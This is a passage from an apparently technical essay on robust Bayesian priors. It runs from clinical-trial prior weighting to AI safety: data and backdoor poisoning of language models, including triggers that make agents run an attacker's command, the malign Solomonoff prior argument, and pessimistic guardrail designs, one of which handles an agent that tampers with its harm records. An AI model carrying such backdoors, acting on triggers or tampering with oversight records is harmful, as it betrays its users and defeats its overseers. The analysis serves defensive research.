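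*On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* (Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues, 2023) works through a trial of secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis. Eight earlier trials had produced a prior for the placebo response rate with a mean of about 26%. Neuenschwander and colleagues give this historical prior a weight of 75% and a uniform prior the other 25%. In the trial, one of six placebo patients responded, which agrees with the earlier results and raises the weight on the historical prior to 88%.

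They then suppose that four of the six had responded. The historical prior gives this result a probability of 4.3%, and the uniform prior gives it 14.3%, so the weight on the historical prior falls to 47.5%. The estimated response rate is 47%, with a 95% interval from 20% to 87%. The historical prior alone would have given 31%, with an interval from 19% to 44%, which excludes the observed rate of 67%.

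If the 25% could go to any distribution, the estimate could be anywhere from 29% to 63%. The robust prior's estimate of 47% depends on the choice of a uniform distribution for the vague part.

This dependence makes the weight hard to elicit. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) describes the usual practice, which is to base the weight on experts' confidence in the historical data and choose the vague component separately. It argues that the same confidence should correspond to a lower historical weight when the vague component is wider. One setting from Weru, Kopp-Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials*, has 15 earlier patients, 20 new ones and a moderate disagreement between the two groups. If the historical weight starts at 50%, it becomes 52% when the vague component carries as much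 information as one patient, but 95% when that component is 20 times as wide. The weight rises so much because a very vague component spreads its probability so thinly that it predicts almost any result badly, which statisticians call Lindley's paradox. To end at 52% with the wider component, the historical weight would have to start at about 5.5%.

Weru and colleagues recommend first choosing the weight according to how plausible it is that the old and new patients are alike, then running simulations to see what happens if that judgement is wrong. In their two-arm example, the historical weight is 50%. If the old and new control groups differ by at most 0.1 standard deviations, borrowing adds up to 9.8 percentage points of power, compared with a test that has the same false-positive rate but doesn't borrow. If they may differ by as much as 0.5, the gain is at most 0.8 points and the false-positive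 rate can rise from 2.5% to about 5%.

Requiring strict control of false positives would determine how large epsilon should be, but it would also remove the benefit of using external data. In a pediatric example in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials*, a 50% weight on adult data lets a trial of 40 children succeed with 12 responders. Restoring the original false-positive rate means raising the required posterior probability from 95% to 98%. The trial then needs 13 responders, the same number as without the adult data.

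Many statisticians use round numbers. Neuenschwander and colleagues think a short menu of historical weights, such as 90%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 10%, will often be enough, and *Qualify-Then-Borrow* (2026) starts at 50%. Others choose the weight from the data. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) includes a rule that uses the smallest vague weight at which the data no longer conflict with the mixture at the 5% level. In the spondylitis trial, this rule would give a vague weight of 0 for four responders out of six, about 15% for five and about 35% for six. Like Berger and Berliner's method, it uses the data twice.

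The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a stricter position in its January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*. It wants sponsors to specify and justify the prior in advance, including how heavily the prior relies on outside data, and to simulate a broad range of conflicts between the prior and the trial. The FDA also warns that in a pediatric trial, adult results used without discounting would often meet the usual standard for success before any child enrolls.

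### The smallest ε that reverses a decision

An agent can also leave ε open and ask how large it would have to be to change the decision. For two acts, let D(θ) be the payoff of the preferred act minus the payoff of the other if θ is true. Let N be the sum of π0(θ)L(θ)D(θ) over all hypotheses, which is positive because the base prior favors the first act. Let W be the largest value of −L(θ)D(θ), which measures how much one unit of free mass can count against that act. In the omission problem, the acts tie when (1−ε)N = εW, so

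decision-reversing ε = N ÷ (N + W).

With the warning light on, N is 0.19 × 1 − 0.04 × 3 = 0.07 and W is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so N ÷ (N + W) is 0.07 ÷ 2.47, the 2.8% mentioned earlier. The 35% for the insertion problem is the ε at which the largest possible clean prior for "unsafe", 0.05 ÷ (1−ε), reaches the break-even value of 1/13. The table gives the ε at which the decision about running the machine reverses at each stage.

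| Evidence | Something left out | Something put in | Possibly both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reading yet | 21% | 80% | 20% |
| Light stays dark | 55% | 91% | 52% |
| Light comes on | 2.8% | 35% | 2.7% |

The order can also be the other way round. For the patient whose prior the seller corrupted, the decision to buy the treatment reverses at 89% if she may have left something out of her prior, but at only 0.9% if someone may have planted a belief in it. An agent that doesn't know whether its prior is missing something or has been tampered with should therefore calculate both numbers.

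Reporting this number is useful mainly because it separates the calculation from the judgement. People who disagree about ε can still agree that the machine decision reverses at 2.8%. Each then has to decide only whether their own ε is above or below that, which is much easier than choosing an exact value. If the number is 55%, nearly everyone will agree on the decision without discussing ε.

Trial statisticians already do something similar, called a tipping-point analysis. *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials* describes one used to assess whether the asthma drug mepolizumab helps adolescents as well as adults. The analysts looked for the smallest weight on the adult results that would give a posterior probability above 97.5% that the drug reduces adolescents' asthma attacks. Doctors could then judge whether that much confidence in the similarity of adults and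 adolescents was reasonable.

One objection is that the decision-reversing ε depends as much on the payoffs as on the prior. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance that the machine will explode and lose 300 units, and that an explosive machine triggers the light as often as any other unsafe one. The decision-reversing ε after the warning then falls from 2.8% to about 0.03%, even though the agent's beliefs have hardly changed. A low value can therefore come from a fragile conclusion or from one very bad outcome, and anyone reporting it should state which hypothesis produces it.

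Reporting the decision-reversing value of ε also makes motivated reasoning easier. Someone who wants to run the machine can look at 2.8% and decide their doubt is about 2%. An agent that makes many decisions this way might treat its prior as nearly perfect in one case and badly flawed in the next. The best protection is to write down at least a rough range for ε before seeing the data, as the FDA wants sponsors to do with their priors, and to report the decision-reversing value next to it. An agent that must act with no person to consult needs such a range anyway.

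### Putting a distribution over ε

A Bayesian may object that uncertainty about ε should have a probability distribution like any other uncertainty, and that averaging over it gives a single prior again. This is true if q is fixed, because averaging (1−ε)π0 + εq over ε gives the same mixture with ε at its mean. Neuenschwander and colleagues checked this in the spondylitis example by replacing the fixed 75% with a distribution whose mean was 75%. The results differed only by simulation error.

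If q is unknown, however, averaging over ε leaves the agent with an ordinary contamination class, with ε fixed at its mean, ε̄. Even if the contaminant differs for each value of ε, the average has the form (1−ε̄)π0 + ε̄q, where q can be any distribution. To get a single prior, the agent would also need a distribution over contaminants, which has the problems described earlier.

An agent that trusts its distribution over ε can therefore use the mean. For example, if it thinks ε is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, it should use 5%, and it leaves the machine off after the warning. An agent that knows only that ε is between 1% and 9% has to use the top of the range under the worst-case rule, because the class for 9% contains the classes for all smaller values.

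A distribution over ε is useful when several priors share the same unknown failure rate, because evidence about one prior then changes the probability that the others are sound. Suppose an expert states many priors, and every failure rate is equally likely at first. Each prior then has a 1/2 chance of being sound. Neuenschwander and colleagues' formulas imply that this chance rises to 2/3 if another of the expert's priors proves sound, and falls to 1/3 if another proves useless.

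## Whether corrupted training amounts to a contaminated prior

The bounds all assume that at most a share ε of the agent's belief is wrong. When a person states a prior, other people can at least judge whether that assumption is reasonable. A learning system's beliefs come from training data, so the assumption becomes a claim about how training turns data into beliefs, and that claim is false for several kinds of corruption.

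### What a limit on foreign belief buys

Suppose an agent predicts a long series of observations with the mixture P = (1−ε)C + εq, where C is the clean prior and q is the foreign part. A common measure of the loss on each prediction is −log2(p) bits, where p is the probability that the agent gave to what then happened. The loss is 1 bit if p was 50% and about 6.6 bits if p was 1%. The total loss is −log2 of the probability that the agent gave to the entire series in advance.

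That probability is at least 1−ε times the probability under C, because q can't contribute less than zero. Taking logarithms gives

total loss of P ≤ total loss of C − log2(1−ε).

With ε at 10%, the mixture's total loss over all predictions is at most 0.15 bits more than that of the clean prior C, and with ε at 50% it is at most 1 bit more. These limits hold whatever q predicts. Whenever q gives an observation a lower probability than C does, Bayes' rule moves weight from q to C, so q soon loses influence if it predicts badly. If C's probabilities are correct and ε is 10%, the mixture will differ from C by more than 10 percentage points on at most about five yes-or-no predictions on average, however long the series is.

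The guarantee holds only if the agent keeps updating. If a system stops learning while q still has 10% of the weight, it can lose up to 0.15 bits on every prediction from then on. The guarantee also requires that the corruption only added belief, since the proof works only if all of C is present in the mixture.

### A foreign hypothesis that is right until it matters

Now suppose q makes the same predictions as C except in one rare case. Earlier observations can't distinguish them, so q's weight stays at 10%. In the rare case, a certain act would lose 50 units according to C and gain 1,000 according to q. The act's expected payoff under the mixture is 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.9 × 50 = 55, so an agent that maximizes expected payoff takes it and loses 50. The agent had given this result a probability of 90%, so its log loss is only 0.15 bits higher than C's. The guarantee still holds, because it limits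 prediction error and doesn't depend on the stakes.

The problem is worse if q predicts ordinary observations slightly better than C does. If q gives each of 100 observations a probability 10% higher than C's, its weight rises from 10% to more than 99.9%, and the mixture is then 10.4 bits ahead of the clean prior. If q gives zero probability to what happens in the rare case, the mixture loses 10.6 bits on that one prediction and ends up 0.15 bits behind. Someone monitoring the agent's accuracy would have seen it outperform the clean agent until the failure.

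An agent that uses the worst-case rule with the pari-mutuel class would refuse the act in both examples, because deleting 10% of its original prior can remove q entirely, which leaves the act with an expected payoff of −50. This protection depends on the 10% limit being correct.

### Hostile hypotheses in the universal prior

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that hypotheses like q could arise in the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, without anyone tampering with it. As Xu (2020) explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, this prior covers every computer program that outputs a string of symbols and gives shorter programs more weight. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

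The universal prior has a guarantee like the one above. If a program n bits long generates the data, the prior's total loss exceeds that program's by at most about n bits. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* mentions an argument that no other prior that a computer can approximate from below has a better prediction bound.

Christiano's argument starts from the fact that a short program can simulate a universe with simple physical laws. Some of these universes would contain intelligent beings, who might work out that agents elsewhere make important decisions using the universal prior. They might then arrange for part of their own universe to reproduce the data such an agent sees. A program that simulates their universe and outputs that part would predict the agent's data correctly. After a long run of correct predictions, the beings could switch to a false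 one when it served their purposes.

The weight of these programs depends on their length. An honest program has to specify the laws of the agent's universe and the place in it where the data appear. A hostile program has to specify a different universe and the place where its output appears, but the beings there can choose a place that takes few bits to describe. They can also concentrate on agents whose decisions matter, which may shorten the program further. If one kind of program were 20 bits shorter overall, it would start with about a million times the weight of the other. Data would not change this ratio as long as both kinds predicted equally well. So ε could be almost 1 or almost 0, and the prior's predictive guarantee is the same in either case.

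Critics doubt that the beings could control the prior's predictions. One objection, in the discussion of *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, a forum question by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, was that they would need to understand the prior well enough to do this with much less computing power than it takes to use the prior. A reply was that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem can differ enormously in efficiency.

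Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, comes to give the argument some credence, though he still has many reservations. He points out that the universal prior doesn't take into account that whatever is making the predictions is itself part of the universe, running on a computer there. He thinks this mistake might create an opening for an attack. A comment on Wyeth's essay responds that nobody could run the universal prior in our universe anyway, and that the argument may or may not apply to the approximations a real robot would use. Charlie Steiner's view is clear from the title of a 2022 post listed in LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*: *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.*

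The objection about approximations seems strong for existing systems, since the argument doesn't show that any of them considers hypotheses containing whole civilizations. But a hypothesis can be right about ordinary cases and wrong about a rare one without containing a civilization.

### A small share of data can be a large share of belief

An adversary who wants to influence a learning system usually can't edit its prior, but he may be able to add records to its data. Suppose he adds 250 false observations, each twice as probable if a certain false hypothesis is true than if it isn't. Each observation doubles the odds of the hypothesis, so together they raise its log-odds by 250 bits, which multiplies the odds by about 10^75. A hypothesis that started with a probability of one in a million would then be nearly certain.

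If the agent has a million records, the 250 false ones are 0.025% of its data. The other 999,750 protect it only if they bear on the same question. Just 250 genuine records, each favoring the truth by two to one, would cancel the false ones exactly. But records that are equally probable whether or not the false claim is true don't change its odds, however many there are.

The density-ratio class describes this damage better than the contamination class, in which ε would have to be practically 1. If at most m records are false, and no record can favor one hypothesis over another by more than two to one, then the clean odds are within a factor of 2^m of the odds the agent now holds. This bound is useful when m is 3 but far too wide when m is 250, and it no longer holds if a single record can shift the odds by any amount. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Non-omniscient backdoor injection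 with one poison sample*, prove for linear models and small neural networks that one bad training example can be enough to install a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, tested how far an attacker could move a Bayesian posterior by only deleting or duplicating genuine records. The attacker knew the model and the data, and the agent applied Bayes' rule correctly without suspecting tampering. One test used data on 404 houses. Deleting or duplicating about 7% of the records reduced the estimated effect of an extra room on a house's price from 3.2 to 0.8, while the estimated effect of the house's age hardly changed.

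Another test used a trial of microcredit (very small loans) with 16,560 businesses in Mexico. With the original data, the estimated effect on profit was −4.71 and the 95% credible interval included zero, so there was no good evidence that the loans helped. After 20 changes (0.12% of the data), the estimate was 6.28 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43. A government relying on this analysis might expand a program it would otherwise have left alone.

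This is close to a worst case, since the original result was uncertain and a real attacker may know less. But a more careful prior would probably not have helped. When Carreau and colleagues repeated the housing test with a different prior, the attack changed similar records. With this much data, the prior had little influence on the posterior, so an agent that put bounds on its prior and trusted its records would have reported a narrow range around the wrong answer.

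### Poisoning experiments on language models

Until recently, researchers who studied poisoned language models assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025) by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

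The backdoor didn't work with 100 poisoned documents but did with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern when they taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and again in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

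A Bayesian learner would behave this way too. Clean text that never contains the trigger is no evidence about what should follow the trigger, so the amount of clean text doesn't affect how many poisoned documents are needed. That number depends on the rule's prior probability and on how strongly each poisoned document supports the rule.

It is less clear how far the figure of 250 applies to more harmful behavior. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the target behavior was producing gibberish rather than, for example, stealing data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

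In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor meant to cause a more harmful behavior, running an attacker's command. They trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens (word fragments), 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then put the models through several stages of clean training to make them agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The table gives the share of test prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, for two kinds of trigger.

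| Parameters | More effective trigger | Less effective trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

All three model sizes had the same poisoned share and number of poisoned documents, but the more effective trigger's success rate differed by a factor of seven across them. So the share and number together don't determine how much of a model's behavior the poison controls.

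Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they scored about the same as clean models on tests of general ability (58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size). They resemble an agent whose foreign hypothesis agrees with the clean prior in every ordinary case, and tests on ordinary cases are equally uninformative about both.

Hu and colleagues also tried much lower poisoning rates with the less effective trigger and the largest model. In single runs, the success rate fell from 20% when 0.1% of the text was poisoned to 1.4% at 0.0005%. The lower rate still amounted to 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier experiments. The command may be harder to teach than gibberish, or the clean training may have removed most of the effect, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Either explanation is a good reason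 not to treat 250 documents as a general constant.

The poisoned share does affect a model's overall quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text with a fraction ε of random corruption and compared their predictions of clean text with those of matching models trained without corruption. The loss of quality was roughly proportional to a non-integer power of ε. They prove that if the training objective depends smoothly on ε around a well-defined optimum, the loss of quality is generally proportional to ε², so halving the corruption would remove three quarters of the damage.

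They explain the difference with a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. For one setting of how common such examples are, the loss is proportional to ε^0.6 when the number of parameters grows in step with the data, and to ε^1.33 when data are far more plentiful. Halving the corruption then removes about 34% and 60% of the loss, respectively. They hypothesize that this model is linked to real language models.

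Their ε is a share of the data, as in Huber's original work, and the 0.15-bit guarantee doesn't apply to it. If poisoned training raises a model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 1%, the model loses about 0.014 bits per token. The total loss passes 0.15 bits after 11 tokens and keeps growing.

The results on backdoors and on overall quality are compatible. Clean text contains plenty of evidence about ordinary language, which counteracts random corruption, but little or no evidence about a trigger that never appears in it.

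### Does a neural network have a prior?

A neural network starts training with random weights. These weights and the network's design make some rules for turning inputs into outputs easier to learn than others, and this can reasonably be called a prior. Poisoned documents don't change this prior because they arrive later, as data. On this view, corrupted training supplies false evidence rather than contaminating the prior.

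The poisoning experiments also show that training differs from Bayes' rule. If a Bayesian treats documents as independent given each hypothesis, their order has no effect on the posterior. Souly and colleagues found that the model needed more poisoned samples when many of them came in the same batch, the group of examples a network processes before it adjusts its weights. They suggest that learning the behavior takes a certain number of separate adjustments. They also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor, although text without the trigger has no bearing on what should follow the trigger, so a network can apparently forget something without seeing evidence against it. Such forgetting may help remove corruption, but it makes a fixed ε hard to justify, because the corrupted share would depend on what the network learned afterwards.

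The contamination formula fits better if the trained model is itself the prior. We can treat a language model as if it gave a weight to each kind of text a document might be, and updated those weights with each word. Poisoning adds a foreign kind of text with a very small weight, say one in a million. Suppose the trigger is a billion times as probable in the foreign kind as in the rest. The foreign kind then has almost no effect on the model's predictions until the trigger appears, when the odds become about 1,000 to 1 in its favor.

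This matches the way backdoored models behave, but it isn't much use for setting bounds. Even an ε of one in a million doesn't limit what happens after the trigger. An agent with an explicit list of hypotheses could delete the foreign one and see what the others predict, but a network has no such list. (Hu and colleagues' results also suggest that what the poison teaches makes a difference. The effect was much stronger when the poisoned text taught the model a false claim than when it showed examples of the behavior. One explanation they offer is that clean training replaces a learned response but leaves a learned belief in place.)

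### Errors that ε can and can't cover

The model handles extra hypotheses well, and it can also handle false records if the agent has a hypothesis about where they came from. With the same 250 false observations, an agent might start with a probability of one in a million for the falsehood and one in a thousand for "it is false, but someone has planted records that support it". Both hypotheses explain the observations equally well, so their odds stay at 1 to 1,000, and the agent ends up with a probability of about 0.1% for the falsehood. An agent that left sabotage out of its hypotheses, or was persuaded to rule it out, would end up nearly certain of the falsehood.

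The model does not cover a corrupted likelihood if the agent takes the likelihood for granted. Suppose someone has swapped the wiring of the machine's warning light, so that it comes on with probability 0.8 when the machine is safe and 0.2 when it is unsafe. The agent, unaware of the swap, takes 100 independent readings from a safe machine. The light will typically be on for 80 of them, which multiplies the agent's odds of "unsafe" by 2^120. With ε at 5%, the upper probability of "safe" is practically zero, and more readings make it smaller.

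If "the wiring is swapped" is one of the hypotheses, the contaminant can put its 5% on a safe machine with swapped wiring. Such a machine explains the readings as well as an unsafe machine with correct wiring does, and the range for "safe" becomes 0% to 51%. The agent doesn't learn much, but its bounds no longer exclude the truth. It can't add a hypothesis for every conceivable fault, because allowing almost any likelihood would bring back the brittleness that Owhadi and colleagues found.

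Deleted hypotheses are harder to cover, because an agent can't give weight to something it can no longer formulate. AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an interview with one of the researchers behind the infra-Bayesian update, includes an example of an agent that is certain the odd-numbered bits in a sequence are fair coin flips, when only a third of them are ones. No amount of data will correct this, because the agent's prior contains no other possibility. It loses an average of about 0.08 bits on each odd position, or 82 bits over a thousand, compared with someone who knows the right proportion.

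Kosoy agrees that a suitable set of distributions could still contain the truth here. A contamination class would contain it too, if the contaminant could be any distribution over whole sequences. But after a few dozen bits, the contaminant could account for nearly all of the posterior, and the probability range for every later bit would be close to 0 to 1, as it was after the irrelevant coin flips. The agent would lose what it knew about the even positions as well. A set that leaves only the odd positions open avoids this, but the agent can choose it only if it knows which part of its beliefs is unreliable.

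Corrupted goals are a different problem, because they can leave every probability correct. With ε at 5%, the worst-case rule under the omission bounds left the machine off after the warning light. If someone changes the agent's payoffs so that an unsafe machine loses 0.3 instead of 3, the lowest expected payoff from running the machine under the same bounds is 0.61, so the agent runs it. The agent could also treat its payoffs as uncertain and include the original ones among its hypotheses, but it would then have to assume that the corruption hadn't removed them.

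For a trained network, it may not be clear which of these errors has occurred. A backdoored agent that runs an attacker's command might have a false belief about what the command does, an altered goal, or a learned response that involves neither. All three can produce the same behavior, but a limit on the corrupted share of belief applies only if the cause is a false belief.

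## AI agents that act on pessimistic bounds

A limit on the corrupted share of an agent's beliefs protects the agent only if it uses that limit when choosing how to act. Several AI researchers have designed agents that do something similar, taking an action only if it looks good, or at least safe, under a pessimistic reading of the agent's own beliefs. None of these designs models contamination of the prior quite as the statisticians did, and the differences determine what happens when part of the agent's beliefs is corrupted.

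### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized reinforcement learner, an agent that learns from experience which acts earn reward. The agent starts with a prior over a list of world-models. Each world-model predicts the agent's observation and its reward, between 0 and 1, after any sequence of acts.

At each step the agent updates its weights on the world-models by Bayes' rule. It then selects models in order of posterior weight, starting with the highest, until together they hold more than a share β of the posterior. Finally, it looks for the plan whose lowest expected reward across the selected models is highest.

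An agent like this would rarely try anything new, so it has a mentor (a person or a trusted program) that can choose an action for it. To decide whether to ask, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's behavior from its posterior, then calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

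In the machine example, the posterior for "safe" after the warning light was 82.6%. With β at 80%, the agent keeps only the model in which the machine is safe, so it runs the machine. With β at 90%, it keeps both models. The worst payoff from running the machine is then −3, compared with 0 for leaving it off, so the agent leaves it off unless it asks the mentor and the mentor runs it. It would also leave the machine off if an unsafe machine lost only 0.01, because that payoff is still below 0. An agent using the contamination score would run the machine in that case, because the lowest expected payoff from running it would be about 0.70.

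A contamination class allows a hypothesis that the prior left out to have up to ε of the weight. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent never considers a model outside its list, but it ignores the weights of the models it keeps and treats each one as if it might have all the weight. This amounts to setting ε to 1 and restricting the contaminant to the kept models.

### The theorem on unprecedented events

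Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns any event E that hasn't happened yet. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, unless the mentor chose the act, is at least

1 − (1−β) ÷ (c × w),

where w is the prior weight of the true world-model, and c × w is the prior weight of what we can call its doomed copy. The doomed copy makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens, after which it predicts a reward of zero forever.

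Until E happens, the data can't distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their weights stays at c. The true model's weight is also unlikely to fall far. The probability that it ever falls to a twentieth of its starting value is at most 5%, and similarly for other fractions. So the doomed copy probably always has more than 1−β of the posterior. The models that the agent drops have less than 1−β between them, so it must keep the doomed copy. Any act that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore picks another act, or defers to the mentor if every act has a worst-case value of zero.

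The main attraction of this design is that nobody has to define "catastrophe", but it rests on several assumptions. Both the true world-model and its doomed copy must be on the list. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that a program can run within certain limits of time and memory, and by considering only events that a program can recognize within similar limits. The mentor must not cause E, and the real rewards must stay above some positive minimum, because otherwise the agent might keep deferring forever.

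Corruption that only adds belief to the prior does little harm. If the added belief makes up a share ε of the prior, the doomed copy keeps at least 1−ε of its original weight, so with ε at 10%, a 1% limit on the chance of failure becomes about 1.1%. Deletion is much worse. If the doomed copy has a prior weight of one in a million, someone who can delete one millionth of the prior can remove the guarantee for that event.

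Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. In one of their examples, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever β is, so it does more than imitate the mentor.

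*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the worst case with a single prior and a very bad possible payoff. Real rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses allow a reward of −L, where L is large. Suppose L is 1,000 and a new act will lead either to a reward of 1 forever or, with probability p, to −1,000 forever. The act's value is 1 − 1,001p, so an agent that can count on 0.9 from familiar acts refuses it if p is above about one in 10,000. If even the best plan has a value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over.

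Like the contamination score, this score adds a weighted worst payoff to an ordinary expectation. But its weight, p, comes from the posterior instead of being fixed at ε, so foreign beliefs can reduce it. If foreign models with 90% of the posterior predict that the new act is safe, p falls to a tenth of what the other models imply. Deleting the hypotheses that predict −L removes the caution altogether.

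Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the optimizing part of the agent never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has triggered it, and their bound doesn't depend on how complex the environment is. They also show how quickly the agent catches up with the best of several mentors, which Cohen and Hutter had not done. The agent catches up slowly, however. With a discount factor of 0.99 (a reward one step later counts for 99% as much), the agent under their schedule follows mentors about 70% of the time around its millionth step and 26% around its billionth. One term in their bound on the total squared shortfall is 6(L+1)²T^(2/3) after T steps. If L is 1,000, the bound is uninformative until T is about 2 × 10²⁰.

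### A guardrail that trusts the most worrying theory

The mentor matters less in a design that only vetoes acts. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a guardrail that estimates the probability that a proposed act will cause harm and blocks the act if the estimate is too high. The guardrail's beliefs are spread over several theories, one of which is correct. An average of the theories' predictions may be too low if the correct theory has little weight. The highest prediction can't be lower than the correct one, but it may come from an implausible theory, so the guardrail has to exclude implausible theories without excluding the correct one.

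If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the guardrail can use the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. Once the true theory has the highest posterior, the chosen theory must predict at least as much harm as the true one. The theorem guarantees that the true theory will eventually have the highest posterior, but doesn't specify how many observations this takes.

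For other kinds of data, Bengio and colleagues use the fact that the posterior probability of the true theory rarely falls far below its prior probability. They rank the theories by posterior probability and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1−δ, the highest probability of harm predicted by any kept theory is never below the true probability of harm. No α meets this condition if the true theory has zero prior probability.

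They tested this on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features add to an arm's average reward. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. It seeks high rewards, but a single reward above a threshold makes the machine explode and ends the episode. Episodes last at most 25 steps, and each guardrail ran for 10,000 episodes.

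With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every arm, so explosions were rare and reward was low. With α near 1, it blocked few arms and the machine often exploded. For values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory let the machine explode often when it allowed a 10% risk per act, because 25 such risks give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

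This experiment is weak support for the pessimistic bound. The true theory had a prior probability of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee needs α below about 0.00005, and the theorem gives no guarantee for α above 0.001. For arms with a true 50% chance of an explosion, large values of α usually gave estimates that were too low. The experiment also favored the method by including the true theory among the candidates.

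Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, the guardrail gives no weight to theories outside its prior and full weight to each theory it keeps. If inserted theories take up 10% of the prior, the chance of failure rises from 5% to at most 5.6%. The insertion can also make the guardrail more cautious, because an added theory cannot lower the maximum unless it displaces others. Deleting the true theory removes the guarantee. Planting evidence also removes it, because the limit on how far the true theory's posterior can fall applies only to data which that theory produced.

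Bengio and colleagues also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. Suppose one theory is that a variable shows whether harm occurred, and another is that it shows whether anyone recorded harm. The two theories make the same predictions until the record first fails, so evidence can't distinguish them before then. With a small enough α, the guardrail will probably keep both theories. If tampering is harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

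Later work has moved away from using the highest harm among plausible theories. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail based on "Scientist AI", a planned system that predicts events without pursuing goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed safety argument for such a predictor. Their guardrail uses one estimate of the posterior and withholds an answer if the log-odds of harm from giving it exceed those from staying silent by too much. They argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training rewards that.

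This guarantee is relative to the posterior, not the truth, and it requires that nobody has selected the data with hostile intent. The design would provide one defense against false records by storing most texts as "someone claimed x" rather than as x, which leaves room for the hypothesis that the claim is a lie. So far, Bengio and colleagues have specified what that conversion must achieve but not an algorithm for it.

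### Contaminated transitions

Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, use the contamination formula itself, but they apply it to what happens after each act. Their agent learns in one environment, such as a simulator, and then has to work in another that may differ. If an act leads to the next state with probabilities p in the training environment, the set of possible probabilities is

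(1−R)p + Rq,

where q may be any distribution over states. As *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it, nature can interfere arbitrarily with each transition, but only with a small probability R.

The usual method, called Q-learning, keeps a table of the long-run value of every act in every state. After each act, it moves the table entry part of the way towards

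reward + γ × V(next state),

where γ is the discount factor and V is the value of the best act in a state. To make this robust, we need the lowest expected next value over the set. By the earlier formula for a lower expectation, this is 1−R times the average of V under p, plus R times the lowest V of any state. The agent doesn't know p, but the state it actually reached is a random draw from p, so V of that state has the right average. The robust update therefore moves the entry towards

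reward + γ × [(1−R) × V(next state) + R × (lowest V of any state)].

Wang and Zou work with costs, so their version uses the highest cost instead of the lowest value. They prove that the table converges to the correct worst-case values and that learning it takes as many samples as ordinary Q-learning, up to a constant factor.

The pessimism in this update makes an agent short-sighted, not necessarily careful. The update's last term is the same whichever act the agent chooses, so in a task that never ends, it can't change which act looks best. The rest of the update is ordinary Q-learning with the smaller discount factor γ(1−R). Suppose γ is 0.99, R is 10%, and an act gains 1 now but loses 5 twenty steps later. An ordinary agent values the later loss at 4.1 and rejects the act. The robust agent uses a discount factor of 0.891, values the loss at 0.5 and accepts. It neglects the distant loss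 because, in its worst case, it will probably have landed in the worst state long before then.

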